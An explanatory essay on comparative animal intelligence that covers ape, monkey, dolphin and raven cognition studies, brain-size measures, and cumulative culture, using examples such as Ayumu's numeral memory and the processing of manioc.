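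A better answer would come from an ape brought up like a child, and researchers have tried this with language. Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, describe a project that gave a bonobo and a girl similar training from the age of three months, with a keyboard of symbols as well as spoken English. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 units of meaning to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. This is only one pair, and language is a harder test than following a pointing finger, but upbringing alone seems unlikely to explain the result.

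Leavens and colleagues are right that the test battery cannot show how much of the social gap comes from evolution. But the cause of the gap matters less to human dominance than the gap itself, because wild chimpanzees don't grow up in human families and won't learn whatever skills those families teach. If upbringing does explain much of the gap, that supports the suspicion that human intelligence is partly a product of culture.

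### Monkeys on the same tests

Schmitt and colleagues gave the battery to 13 long-tailed macaques and 5 olive baboons at the German Primate Center. The ancestors of these monkeys separated from those of apes and humans 24 to 29 million years ago, and their brains are much smaller than a chimpanzee's. If the battery measures intelligence and intelligence increases with brain size, the monkeys should have done clearly worse than chimpanzees.

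Chimpanzees did not outperform monkeys on most of the tests. Monkeys and apes did not differ reliably in judging quantities, in communication or in social learning, where all of them scored close to zero. Chimpanzees beat the macaques on the spatial tasks but did not reliably beat the baboons. They beat both monkeys on the causal tasks, mainly because no monkey used the stick in one of them, and the difference disappeared without that task. The macaques did significantly better than the chimpanzees on the tasks meant to test theory of mind, the understanding of what others want, see or know.

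The macaques looked where the experimenter looked on 57 per cent of trials, compared with 45 per cent for the German children and 22 per cent for the chimpanzees. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that following someone's gaze can be a simple reflex, and that the macaques may have been slower to lose interest in the experimenter. The macaques' higher score therefore doesn't show that they understand other minds better than children do.

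Chimpanzees may score about the same as monkeys because they are no cleverer at these tasks, or because the test battery is too blunt to detect the difference. Schmitt and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They note that the social tasks, which come from research on child development, may be too hard for any animal, while the physical ones may be too easy to separate good performers from very good ones. (Ravens have since scored about as well as apes on an adapted version of the battery.) Comparisons across many kinds of task, cited by Schubiger and colleagues, favour the second explanation because great apes come out above other primates. But if the battery can't reliably distinguish macaques from chimpanzees, it is also weak evidence that chimpanzees and toddlers are equals, and their tie on the physical tasks may partly reflect how easy those tasks are.

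### Ayumu and the numerals

The most famous case of an ape beating people comes from Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute, where the primatologist Tetsuro Matsuzawa taught a chimpanzee called Ai to recognise Arabic numerals. Her son Ayumu, born in 2000, learned to touch numerals on a screen in ascending order. Matsuzawa's *Primate Memory* describes two memory tests that grew out of this training. In the masking task, white squares cover the remaining numerals as soon as the chimpanzee touches the first one, so it can study the screen for as long as it likes before starting. In the limited-hold task, the computer covers all the numerals after a fixed time, sometimes as short as 210 milliseconds. In both tasks, the chimpanzee must then touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hide.

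Ayumu got all five numerals in the right order about 79 per cent of the time when they were shown for 210 milliseconds. Someone touching five squares at random would succeed once in 120 attempts. None of the nine people who tried the same task in the original 2007 experiment came close to his score.

But Ayumu had practised and the people had not. According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, the chimpanzees trained for a year in four 50-trial sessions a week, or about 10,000 trials in total. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, reported that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practising the task. In 2010 the psychologists Cook and Wilson reported that two university students substantially outperformed him after training. The economist Jason Collins had described the Kyoto research in 2012 under the title *Chimps 1, Humans 0*. He later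 published a correction, *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, concluding that the claim of superior memory "doesn't hold up".

Matsuzawa still maintains that no human has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy on nine numerals. This doesn't contradict the training studies, because his claim is about the masking task, while they used the limited-hold task, which has a fixed viewing time. Matsuzawa says people usually need 10 to 20 seconds to memorise nine positions. Ayumu may well be faster than anyone tested so far, but the training studies had only two trained volunteers each, a small sample to compare with the best performer in a decades-long project.

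Even if Ayumu, a young chimpanzee, doesn't beat trained people, he can take in five ordered positions in a fifth of a second. Once, when a noise distracted him, he still touched them correctly ten seconds later. Stuart Russell goes too far in conceding that chimpanzees beat people at remembering digits, but they come close enough that this kind of memory can't be what puts humans in charge.

### Competitive games

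The work that Collins heard about in 2012 concerned games as well as memory. The economist Colin Camerer and his co-authors, including Matsuzawa, published it in 2014. Six of the Kyoto chimpanzees played in mother-offspring pairs. Each animal touched the left or right side of its own screen without knowing the other's choice. One of them, the matcher, won pieces of apple if both chose the same side, and the other won if they chose different sides.

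A player in such a game has to be unpredictable, but that doesn't always mean choosing each side half the time. Suppose the matcher wins three pieces of apple for a match on the left and one for a match on the right, while the mismatcher wins two pieces for any mismatch. If the mismatcher goes left with probability q, the matcher can expect 3q pieces from choosing left and 1 − q from choosing right. The matcher can exploit any difference between these amounts, so the mismatcher should make them equal by setting q = 1/4. The matcher should choose each side half the time, because the mismatcher's rewards are the same on both sides. These two strategies are the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. This is counterintuitive, because the extra apple on the left should change the mismatcher's behaviour but not the matcher's, even though only the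 matcher can win it.

The chimpanzees' choices were very close to the equilibrium and shifted in the predicted direction when the experimenters changed the rewards. The choices of people who played the same games, in Japan and at Bossou in Guinea, were further from it.

This is a real but narrow success for the chimpanzees. A player can approach the equilibrium by gradually favouring whichever side has recently brought more rewards and watching for habits in the opponent, without planning or knowing what an equilibrium is. The chimpanzees had also spent years working at touchscreens for food. Most importantly, the experimenters fixed the options. In a dispute over a mango tree, people can add options that a chimpanzee cannot counter, such as using dogs or a rifle.

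### Changing one's mind

Chimpanzees can also weigh evidence. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) hid food in one of two boxes at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda, where Herrmann and colleagues had also tested apes. Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) describes the first experiment. In some trials, a chimpanzee heard something rattle in one box, which is weak evidence of food, and chose a box. The experimenter then turned the other box to show food through a glass pane, which is strong evidence, and let the chimpanzee choose again. In other trials, the strong evidence came first. An animal that always followed the latest clue would switch in both kinds of trial, while one that always kept its first choice would switch in neither.

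The chimpanzees tended to switch when the new evidence was stronger and keep their first choice when it was weaker. Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025) reports that they made the rational choice two to three times as often as the irrational one. In a second experiment, a rattle was the stronger evidence and traces of food the weaker, and the result was the same. This suggests that the animals were comparing the clues and had no fixed preference for sight over sound.

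*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference talk, describes a test of whether chimpanzees notice when a clue has lost its value. The 22 chimpanzees first chose a box because they saw what looked like food through blurry glass or heard a rattle. The experimenter then revealed that the "food" was a picture of an apple stuck to a screen, or that a stone could have made the noise. The chimpanzees had no new evidence for the other box, but they switched to it significantly more often than when the experimenter revealed a clear screen or a leaf, which left the original clue intact.

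Adult chimpanzees may be better than some children at checking before they choose. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review, describes an experiment by O'Madagain and colleagues in which lenses made the larger of two rewards look smaller from a second angle. When the two views conflicted, apes and five-year-olds peeked into the reward boxes from above before making a final choice, but three-year-olds did not.

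The results changed when the conflict came from a partner. Children of both ages checked the boxes again if a partner pointed to a different one, while the chimpanzees ignored the disagreement. In later work at Ngamba Island, however, chimpanzees that could see whether a competitor had looked at the evidence gave way more often when only the competitor had looked than when only they had. This effect was much weaker than in the experiments without a partner (p = 0.043, compared with p < 0.001).

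Schleihauf told Scientific American, for *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, that humans may also weigh evidence through discussion: "We give and ask for reasons." If she is right, a chimpanzee can correct its own mistake about a box, but discussion also lets people correct mistakes that none of them would have noticed alone. Chimpanzees seem to get little of that benefit.

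### Two theories of the gap

The cultural intelligence hypothesis and its main recent rival differ on what would turn an ape into a competitor. According to Herrmann and colleagues, a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills. Adults reason well about numbers or machines largely because they were good at learning from others as toddlers. On this view, an ape with an ordinary ape's memory but a child's talent for learning from others would have taken the crucial step, and its descendants could develop the other human skills.

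Cantlon and Piantadosi think that psychologists have spent too long looking for one special talent, such as social learning, grammar or tool use. Their information capacity theory holds that humans differ mainly because their brains store and pass on more information per unit of time. This greater capacity would help with sentences, tools and other people's intentions. They link it to the larger number of nerve cells in the human cortex, which grows for longer before birth than the cortex of other primates. On this view, an ape that learned well from others but lacked this capacity would soon reach the limit of what it could take in.

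Cantlon and Piantadosi first cite tasks that don't depend on culture or social interaction. In one, the participant sees three wooden objects and finds food under the odd one out. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials on average to reach 90 per cent accuracy, and monkeys needed 3,508. Children aged three to five needed 203, and six-year-olds needed 96. No species could have evolved a special ability for this task, so the difference looks like one of general learning speed. However, human children already know words such as "different", and Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that instruction explains part of the children's lead.

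The bonobo that grew up with language training could follow spoken requests it had never heard before, such as one to put a ball on some pine needles, and it knew the difference between putting water in the Coke and putting Coke in the water. It had trouble with requests to give two foods to one person, which are no harder grammatically but contain one more thing to remember.

### From a difference of degree to a difference in kind

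Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that a modest increase in memory can be enough to produce algebra, and they use the sequence ABAB to show how. An animal that can hold only three items at a time sees ABA or BAB. Neither contains a repeated pair, so the animal can't discover that AB has occurred twice and can only memorise the letters. An animal that can hold four items can find the rule "say the pair again", which also works for CDCD and for sequences of any length.

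Their more general version uses a computer model that looks for short programs to describe a sequence. For example, "abb, three times" is a shorter description of the nine letters abbabbabb. For sequences of up to about four or five items, the shortest program is generally no shorter than the sequence itself. So even a perfect learner that could hold only that many items in memory would find almost no patterns in the world.

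An animal that remembers only the last letter can predict the sequence ABAB perfectly by learning that B follows A and A follows B, without recognising any pair. But it can't apply the pattern to C and D straight away. A fair test of the theory therefore has to use new symbols, because success with familiar ones proves little.

Computer science offers a more exact example. A machine has to keep count to check whether a row of a's is followed by the same number of b's, and longer rows need larger counts. A machine with a fixed number of memory states fails once the rows are long enough. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite a proof that any machine whose memory grows more slowly than log(log n), where n is the length of the input, can solve only the problems that a machine with a fixed memory can. Above that threshold, machines can solve new kinds of problems.

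Taken literally, the proof applies to people as well as chimpanzees, because every brain is finite. Most readers will lose track of who did what in "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed". But people can handle more complexity than chimpanzees before they lose track, and that can still matter enormously in practice, because many useful abilities require relating a minimum number of parts. An analogy such as "a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse" has four parts, and a mind that can relate only three of them can't use it.

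The chimpanzee Ayumu can remember five numerals after a glance, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that chimpanzees fail at four-part relations because they can't hold four things in mind. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that chimpanzees fell behind people at six numerals, with 65 per cent accuracy against 80, and do much worse in most other memory tasks. In the card game where players turn over pairs, chimpanzees struggle to keep track of even four cards, while people manage more than twelve. Cantlon and Piantadosi also accept that capacity may differ between kinds of material. That is reasonable, but capacity looks less like a single global quantity as those differences grow.

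### What would separate the two theories

Both theories can explain the 2007 results. To defenders of cultural intelligence, toddlers beat apes on social tasks because they have special social skills. Cantlon and Piantadosi can say that the physical tasks were undemanding, whereas learning from a demonstration means taking in information at someone else's pace. They also cite the view that an ape can do anything a child can until the age of about three, which would make two and a half too early for a general advantage to show. (O'Madagain's experiment, in which apes did something that three-year-olds did not, fits this well enough.)

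The most direct test would vary the amount of information in a task separately from whether the task is social or physical. Researchers could give the same apes and children social and physical problems with two, three, four and five elements. If the capacity theory is right, the children's lead should grow with the number of elements and be about the same on both kinds of problem. If the cultural hypothesis is right, young children should lead on the social problems even with only two elements, and have little or no lead on the matching physical ones.

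The evidence is mixed on whether social skill depends on a general capacity for thinking. Herrmann and colleagues found that in all three species, individuals with better self-control scored higher on physical tasks but not on social ones, whereas a single general capacity should have helped with both. They also note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones, so social skill can evolve without a general improvement in thinking. But Cantlon and Piantadosi cite a finding that the ability to combine several relations accounts for 80 per cent of the age-related variation in how well three- to five-year-olds understand false beliefs. That ability isn't specifically social, and it improves as children grow.

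A second test would use apes that have learned symbols. Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" can solve problems about relations between relations that other chimpanzees usually fail. If symbols help by letting them hold more information in a limited memory, as Cantlon and Piantadosi think, the benefit should be largest on problems with many parts, whether or not those problems involve another individual.

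The capacity theory also risks being circular unless researchers can measure capacity separately from the abilities it is supposed to explain. Cantlon and Piantadosi admit that capacity is hard to measure directly. Reaction speed and memory span are the obvious candidates, but no one has yet measured them in apes and children of matched experience and used the results to predict who will pass the harder tests.

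## Dolphins, and the question of which species comes second

Cantlon and Piantadosi link human intelligence to the number of nerve cells in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. If intelligence depended on something so simple, anatomists could find the second most intelligent species by weighing brains or counting cells. They have done both, but the answer depends on which measure they use.

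### Brain mass and the encephalization quotient

By weight of brain, humans don't even come first. An orca's brain is about four times as heavy as a person's, an elephant's is three times as heavy, and a bottlenose dolphin's is slightly heavier. But large animals tend to have large brains whether or not they are clever, so the American psychologist Harry Jerison devised the encephalization quotient, or EQ. This is the ratio of an animal's brain mass to the mass expected for its body size. Cairó (2017), in *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures*, gives the formula as

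EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

with both masses in grams. The part in brackets is the brain mass of a typical mammal of that size, so an average mammal has an EQ of 1. The power of two-thirds reflects geometry, because an animal's surface area grows more slowly than its volume.

The minke whale's brain is nearly twice as heavy as a human's but small for a mammal of its size, so its EQ is low. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) reports a brain of 2,684 grams and an average body mass for the species of 6.76 tonnes, or 6,760,000 grams. The cube root of that body mass is about 189, which squared is roughly 35,700. Multiplying by 0.12 gives an expected brain mass of about 4,290 grams, and dividing 2,684 by 4,290 gives an EQ of 0.63.

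The table applies the same formula to six species, using round figures for body mass.

| Species | Brain (g) | Body (kg) | EQ | Cortical neurons (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 6,052 | 4,000 | 2.0 | 4.7 (predicted) |
| African elephant | 4,420 | 5,000 | 1.3 | 5.6 |
| Bottlenose dolphin | 1,559 | 200 | 3.8 | 2.1 (predicted) |
| Human | 1,460 | 70 | 7.2 | 16.3 |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 50 | 2.8 | 6 to 7 |
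| Raven | 14 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The dolphin's brain mass comes from *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums may limit* (Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues, 2019), and the raven's figures come from a 2016 study of bird brains by Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues. The other brain masses and neuron counts come from Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, whose equation for whales and hoofed animals also gives the dolphin's neuron count. Birds have no layered cortex, so the raven's count is for the pallium, the part of a bird's brain that has similar functions.

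Excluding humans, the orca ranks first by brain mass, the dolphin by EQ and the chimpanzee by number of neurons. Adding more species makes the ranking even less stable. Gorillas and orangutans have an estimated 8 to 9 billion cortical neurons, more than chimpanzees have. Scientific American's *Animal Intelligence and the Evolution of the Human Mind* notes that gibbons and some capuchin monkeys have higher EQs than chimpanzees, although most researchers consider chimpanzees more intelligent.

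In *Multivariate Meta-Analysis of Brain-Mass Correlations in Eutherian Mammals*, Steinhausen, Zehl and colleagues (2016) compared 115 species and found that the usual measures are only weakly correlated. Brain mass and EQ had a correlation of 0.11, where 1 means they rise together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The brain's share of body mass had a correlation of 0.22 with EQ and −0.28 with brain mass. The southern flying squirrel ranked first by that share, at 3.6 per cent, while humans were level with the house mouse at about 2 per cent.

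EQ also has problems. If the dolphin in the table gained 50 kilograms of blubber, its EQ would fall from 3.8 to 3.3, though it would be no less clever. The result also depends on which animals set the standard. In *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, Waugh and Thewissen (2021) prefer to compare whales with their hoofed relatives on land instead of with all mammals, and they explain that researchers disagree about whether the power in the formula should be nearer two-thirds or three-quarters. *Bias and Misrepresentation of Science Undermines Productive Discourse on Animal Welfare Policy*, a critique of claims about captive orcas, points out that the same volume of brain can hold very different numbers of neurons in different groups of animals.

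### The dispute over whale neurons

Counting the neurons directly should avoid that last problem, but the counts for whales differ by a factor of four or more. In 2007 the Danish researchers Nina Eriksen and Bente Pakkenberg estimated that the minke whale's cortex has 12.8 billion neurons. They used stereology, which involves cutting the brain into thin slices, counting the neurons inside small frames at sampled spots and scaling up to the whole volume. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, used the same method on ten long-finned pilot whales from a hunt in the Faroe Islands and estimated 37.2 billion, almost twice their figure for humans. Ridgway and colleagues, who also counted cells in slices, concluded that orcas have even more.

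Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues used a different method on one minke whale. They cut the right half of its cortex into 148 blocks and ground each block up in detergent until only loose cell nuclei remained. They stirred the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, then counted those in small drops, using an antibody to identify the ones from neurons. Doubling the result to cover both halves gave 3.2 billion neurons, a quarter of the earlier estimate and close to the 3.4 billion they would expect in a non-primate mammal with a cortex that heavy.

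They attribute the earlier figure to undersampling. Eriksen and Pakkenberg had counted at most 215 neurons per brain, or less than one per frame. Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 per brain.

Small samples can't be the whole explanation, though. If the frames fall at random, a count of 200 neurons will typically be wrong by about 7 per cent, and is about as likely to be too low as too high. The estimates for all ten pilot whales were between 29 and 46 billion neurons, whereas the rule for hoofed animals predicts about 3 billion for a closely related species. An error that large and consistent requires a bias. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues identify one in the work of Ridgway and colleagues, who averaged the layers of the cortex as if all were equally thick. The outermost layer is thick but contains few neurons. In the orca it had about 500 per cubic millimetre, compared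 with 37,000 in the layer beneath.

The newer method could undercount neurons. If the antibody failed to mark some of the whale's neurons, they would have been counted among the other cells, which totalled 133 billion. Even ten billion missed neurons would have inflated that total by only about 8 per cent, too little to notice. A direct count on fin whales in the 1950s found 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram, between the 2,400 or so in the new minke study and the 11,000 that the old estimate implies.

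The low figure is probably nearer the truth for the minke whale, since it fits the results of the same method in dozens of other mammals. It is less certain for dolphins, because the minke is a filter-feeding whale and the table's figures for the orca and the bottlenose dolphin are extrapolations. Ridgway and colleagues found that neurons were more densely packed in an orca than in a Cuvier's beaked whale of similar body size, even though the orca's brain was three times as heavy. If density fell with brain size by the same rule in all whales, the orca's neurons would have been less densely packed.

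A neuron may also do less in one species than in another. Minke whale neurons have fewer branches and contact points than those of the giraffe, a distant relative. The whale neurons also contain a protein involved in producing heat, which fits neuroscientist Paul Manger's theory that whales evolved big brains partly to keep them warm in cold seas. Fox, in *The Social Cetaceans*, replies that Manger used wrong water temperatures for several species, and that the link between temperature and relative brain size disappeared when other researchers corrected the figures.

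### What dolphins can do

Dolphins owe some of their reputation to John Lilly, an American doctor who set up a laboratory in the Virgin Islands around 1960 to learn to talk with them. NASA provided some of the money. Lilly believed dolphins had a language and gave some of them LSD while trying to decode it, but he never succeeded. Later researchers have been more careful, and several of their findings are impressive.

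A young bottlenose dolphin develops its own whistle, which it uses to let others know where it is. In 2013 Stephanie King and Vincent Janik tested whether these signature whistles work like names. They recorded wild dolphins off eastern Scotland and played back computer-made copies that kept a whistle's tune but not the animal's voice. Dolphins often called back to a copy of their own whistle, but rarely to a copy of another dolphin's. This is close to answering to a name, although it doesn't show that dolphins use the whistles to discuss an absent companion.

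Dolphins also remember these whistles for years. In a study from the same year, Jason Bruck worked with 43 dolphins at six facilities that had exchanged animals for breeding. He played each dolphin the whistles of strangers until it lost interest, and then the whistle of a former tank-mate. The dolphins paid more attention to their old companions' whistles, however long they had been apart. One female responded to the whistle of another she had last lived with 20 years earlier.

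In Honolulu, Louis Herman's team taught a dolphin named Akeakamai gestures whose order mattered. "Pipe, hoop, fetch" meant that she should take the hoop to the pipe, and "hoop, pipe, fetch" meant the reverse. She carried out many sequences she had never seen, and the trainers wore opaque goggles so that she couldn't take cues from their eyes. Fox describes a later study in which two dolphins followed instructions on a screen almost perfectly after one exposure, even when two white circles had replaced the trainer.

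Fox goes too far in concluding that dolphins' mental skills surpass those of any other animal, and in saying that no primate understands human pointing without training. Apes brought up among people have coped with pointing and unfamiliar requests. Akeakamai's record looks about as good as the best ape's, and she too had years of daily practice with people.

The mirror test is harder to interpret. In 2001 Diana Reiss and Lori Marino drew ink marks on two captive dolphins in New York, in places the animals could see only in a mirror. As a control, they sometimes went through the same motions without ink. When marked, the dolphins went to the mirror and turned the marked part of their bodies towards it. A chimpanzee touches the mark with a finger, which a dolphin cannot do, so critics object that the observers had to judge from posture what the dolphin was looking at.

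*Bias and Misrepresentation of Science* describes the stages animals usually go through in front of a mirror. They first treat the reflection as another animal, then make odd movements as if to check whether it moves with them, and finally use it to inspect parts of themselves. Only the last stage counts as self-recognition, which researchers have claimed for bottlenose dolphins, elephants, several apes, one bird and one fish. If the fish really passed, the test is a poor way to find which species comes second to humans, because either self-recognition is much more widespread than people assumed or the test is easier than it looks.

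Wild dolphins have traditions as well. In Shark Bay, some break off a sea sponge and wear it over the beak as protection from sharp stones and stinging animals while they probe the seabed for hidden fish. Most sponge users are female, and the habit passes mainly from mother to calf. Other dolphins in the same channels hunt without sponges, so habitat alone can't explain it. Genes are harder to rule out because the habit runs in families, but calves spend several years beside their mothers and have ample chance to learn it.

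Some traditions involve teamwork. At Cedar Key in Florida, one dolphin drives fish towards a line of others, and in each group researchers followed, the same dolphin always did the driving. At Laguna in Brazil, dolphins herd mullet towards fishermen standing in the shallows, who cast their nets when a dolphin makes a distinctive dive. Both the dolphins and the fishermen catch more fish when they get the timing right. Fox notes that Aristotle reported dolphins working with fishermen more than two thousand years ago.

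### Ravens, and why there is no clear second

No one has given dolphins the set of tests that psychologists used to compare apes with toddlers, and many of the tasks would make little sense for an animal in a pool. Ravens have taken a version of it. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020) reports on eight ravens that the researchers raised by hand at a research institute in southern Germany and tested at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months old. The birds did nine tasks about objects and six about dealing with others. They chose a cup by pecking at it or pointing with their beaks.

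The ravens scored similarly to the chimpanzees and orangutans in the original study, except on tasks that involved tracking the location of objects, which the apes did better. The ravens were slightly behind on cause and effect and on communication. They scored about as well at four months as they did a year later.

Several things make the result less remarkable than it sounds. The ravens were not tested on raking in food with a stick, the task on which chimpanzees had most clearly beaten children. Eight birds, one of which dropped out early, are too few to detect modest differences. The two people who tested the ravens had also raised them. Parrots did no better than chance on similar tests given by people who had not raised them, although other experiments have found parrots very capable. Macaques had also roughly matched chimpanzees on the original tests, so ravens are not unusual in doing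 so. Still, a chimpanzee's brain weighs about thirty times as much as a raven's, and anyone judging intelligence by brain mass would not have expected their scores to be close.

"The second most intelligent species" would have a clear meaning if one nonhuman animal beat all the others at most kinds of problem, or if abilities rose and fell together across species. There is some sign of this among primates, since great apes tend to do better than monkeys on many kinds of task. But apes, dolphins and birds have hardly ever been given the same tests, and the results that exist favor different animals for different abilities. Chimpanzees are the better toolmakers, dolphins are far better at imitating sounds, and ravens may be better than either at remembering where they hid food. Ranking them would require someone to decide how much each ability counts, which the evidence doesn't settle.

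Uncertainty about which species comes second barely weakens the claim that no other species threatens human dominance, because that claim covers every candidate. But it makes the usual explanation harder to test. If no one can say how far behind humans dolphins are, no one can say that this gap keeps them from being a threat, and dolphins have more obvious handicaps.

### What water and a body without hands rule out

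Fire is the clearest case, because even an animal with human hands could not keep a fire going underwater. A fire needs fuel, oxygen and enough heat to keep the fuel burning. Water soaks the fuel, keeps out the air and, by an estimate that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cite, draws heat from a body 90 times as fast as air does.

Almost all metalworking requires fire. Copper melts at 1,085 °C and iron at 1,538 °C, and early smelters needed charcoal, which people make by heating wood with little air. Gold and copper also occur as pure nuggets, which people hammered cold before they learned to smelt. To do the same, a dolphin would have to hold the nugget still on a stone and swing another stone through water, which slows every blow. Pottery, glass, engines and guns also depend on high temperatures, so dolphins could not make them either.

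Other technologies are possible underwater in principle but very hard for a dolphin. It can grip only with its mouth, so it cannot hold one thing while it works on another, which is necessary for tying a knot, sharpening a stone or fitting a handle. It also needs its mouth to catch food, so a dolphin with a sponge on its beak has to drop the sponge to eat what it finds.

Dolphins also have trouble storing goods, because they can carry only a mouthful at a time, and food left in the sea drifts away, rots or attracts scavengers. People solved similar problems on land with baskets, jars and walls, which take hands to make. So a dolphin group can't save food from a good season for a bad one, or use a surplus to feed members who do something other than hunt.

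In practice, what dolphins know lasts only as long as living dolphins remember it and pass it on. A dolphin could in principle make a lasting record by scratching a rock with a stone held between its teeth, but other dolphins would have to return to the same rock to read it before algae and barnacles covered the mark.

These limits come from dolphins' bodies and habitat, so they are not evidence about dolphins' minds. Greater intelligence would not make a species with flippers leave more tools behind. If dolphins had human minds, they could plan, speak, organise raids on fishing nets and perhaps make some waters dangerous for swimmers and small boats. They still could not build a ship or a rifle or come ashore, and people could hunt them from the air. Dolphins would be no competitive threat to humanity even if they were as intelligent as people, so the intelligence gap isn't needed to explain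 why they don't pose one.

Octopuses can handle objects well but have not developed anything like human technology, so dexterity is not enough by itself. They have eight flexible arms lined with suckers, and they can open jars and pull apart shellfish. Veined octopuses in Indonesia carry coconut shells across the seabed and later shelter inside them. Living in water is part of what holds octopuses back, but most also live for only a year or two and spend nearly all of that time alone. A female usually dies at about the time her eggs hatch, so her young have to learn for themselves what she had worked out.

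Chimpanzees have almost everything that dolphins and octopuses lack. They live on dry land, in groups, often for more than thirty years, and the young stay near their mothers for most of their childhood. Their short thumbs make fine work awkward, but some chimpanzees crack nuts with stone hammers and strip twigs to fish for termites. Yet no wild chimpanzees make fire, keep stores or leave records, and neither water nor a lack of hands can explain why.

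## Knowledge that builds up over generations

In the Taï forest of Ivory Coast, archaeologists have dug up stones that chimpanzees used to crack nuts about 4,300 years ago. Chimpanzees there still crack nuts with stones in much the same way. In that time, people went from bronze tools to spacecraft, although their brains barely changed. The usual explanation is cumulative culture, meaning skills and knowledge that people learn from each other and improve over generations.

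### How a society comes to know more than its members

In cumulative culture, someone invents a useful technique, others copy it accurately, someone improves it, and the group keeps the improved version until someone improves it again. The entry on the subject in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, compares this to a ratchet, which turns forwards but can't slip back. If people copy badly, they lose each improvement before anyone can add to it, and every generation starts from roughly the same place.

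The preparation of bitter manioc shows what the loop can produce. Manioc, also called cassava, is a starchy root that feeds many people in the Amazon. It contains a compound that releases cyanide when the root's cells break. Tukanoan women in the north-western Amazon scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the liquid from the fibre and starch. They boil the liquid into a drink and leave the fibre and starch for two days before baking them. Grating mixes the compound with an enzyme in the root that breaks it down, and the washing, waiting and heat remove most of the cyanide.

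A cook working alone would have trouble discovering all this. Boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so she would have good reason to think the manioc was safe. But cyanide can do serious long-term harm in amounts too small to taste, as Richerson and Boyd (2020) explain in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*. The damage may take years to appear, and by then she would be unlikely to connect it with a skipped step. If she left out the two-day wait, the bread would taste fine and she would save a lot of work. A cook who relies on her own judgment is therefore more likely to poison her family with manioc than one who follows her mother's method.

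Nobody knows how the procedure arose, but it could have developed without anyone understanding it. Suppose one household happens to wash its pulp for longer, and its members stay healthier. If the neighbours copy whichever households seem to be doing best, longer washing will spread, even if they credit that household's health to something else.

Maxime Derex and colleagues produced a similar effect in a 2019 laboratory experiment. They asked people to place weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. People worked in chains of five, and each person after the first saw the previous person's last settings. The wheels got faster along the chain, but the people at the end understood the physics no better than those at the beginning. OECS still treats it as an open question how much cumulative culture depends on people's ability to reason about causes.

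Portuguese traders took manioc to Africa from the sixteenth century without the Amazonian methods of processing it. African farmers developed their own ways of soaking and fermenting it, but some communities still suffer outbreaks of konzo, a cyanide-linked disease that permanently paralyses the legs. The outbreaks tend to come when drought or war leads people to shorten the processing.

Intelligent adults can be nearly helpless without the right knowledge passed down from earlier generations. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* describes Robert Burke's 1860 expedition across the Australian desert, which had advanced equipment and long exposure to the local environment. Burke and his deputy still starved, beside a creek where the Yandruwandha people lived. The explorers had been eating nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless prepared properly, and they probably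 didn't know how to prepare it. The one survivor of their party lived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

Individual intelligence still matters, because people have to notice problems and try things before there is anything to copy. Richerson and Boyd claim that fairly weak intelligence, applied by many people over many generations, can produce things no single genius could invent. They point out that even paper clips and dinner forks went through a series of poorer designs. Chimpanzees with the same loop might therefore become formidable without becoming much cleverer, so it matters which parts of it they already have.

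### Copying or reinventing

A young chimpanzee that fishes for termites beside its mother may have learned the technique by copying her, which is called know-how copying. Or it may have learned from her only that termites are food and that mounds are worth poking, and worked out the technique for itself.

Some researchers, including Claudio Tennie, think that apes nearly always reinvent behaviours instead of copying them. They propose that each ape species has a "zone of latent solutions", the set of behaviours that its members can work out individually in suitable conditions. In their view, other apes help only by drawing attention to the right food or place, and a whole community can end up with the same habit without any ape copying another's actions. If this is right, ape culture can't build up very far, because no ape can acquire a skill that it couldn't have invented.

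The best evidence for this view comes from captive apes that invented skills that observers had thought were traditions. Chimpanzees with no relevant experience have scooped algae from water with sticks, and gorillas have worked out how to eat stinging nettles. Apes have also failed to copy arbitrary gestures that people showed them.

Nut cracking is the most disputed case. *Do Chimpanzees Use Weight to Select Hammer Tools?* describes a chimpanzee placing a nut on a flat stone and striking it with another stone. To do this, the chimpanzee must control two tools and get two positions right in sequence. At Bossou in Guinea, young chimpanzees first manage it between the ages of three and a half and six, and some never do. Chimpanzees across most of East and Central Africa don't crack nuts, even where they have nuts and stones.

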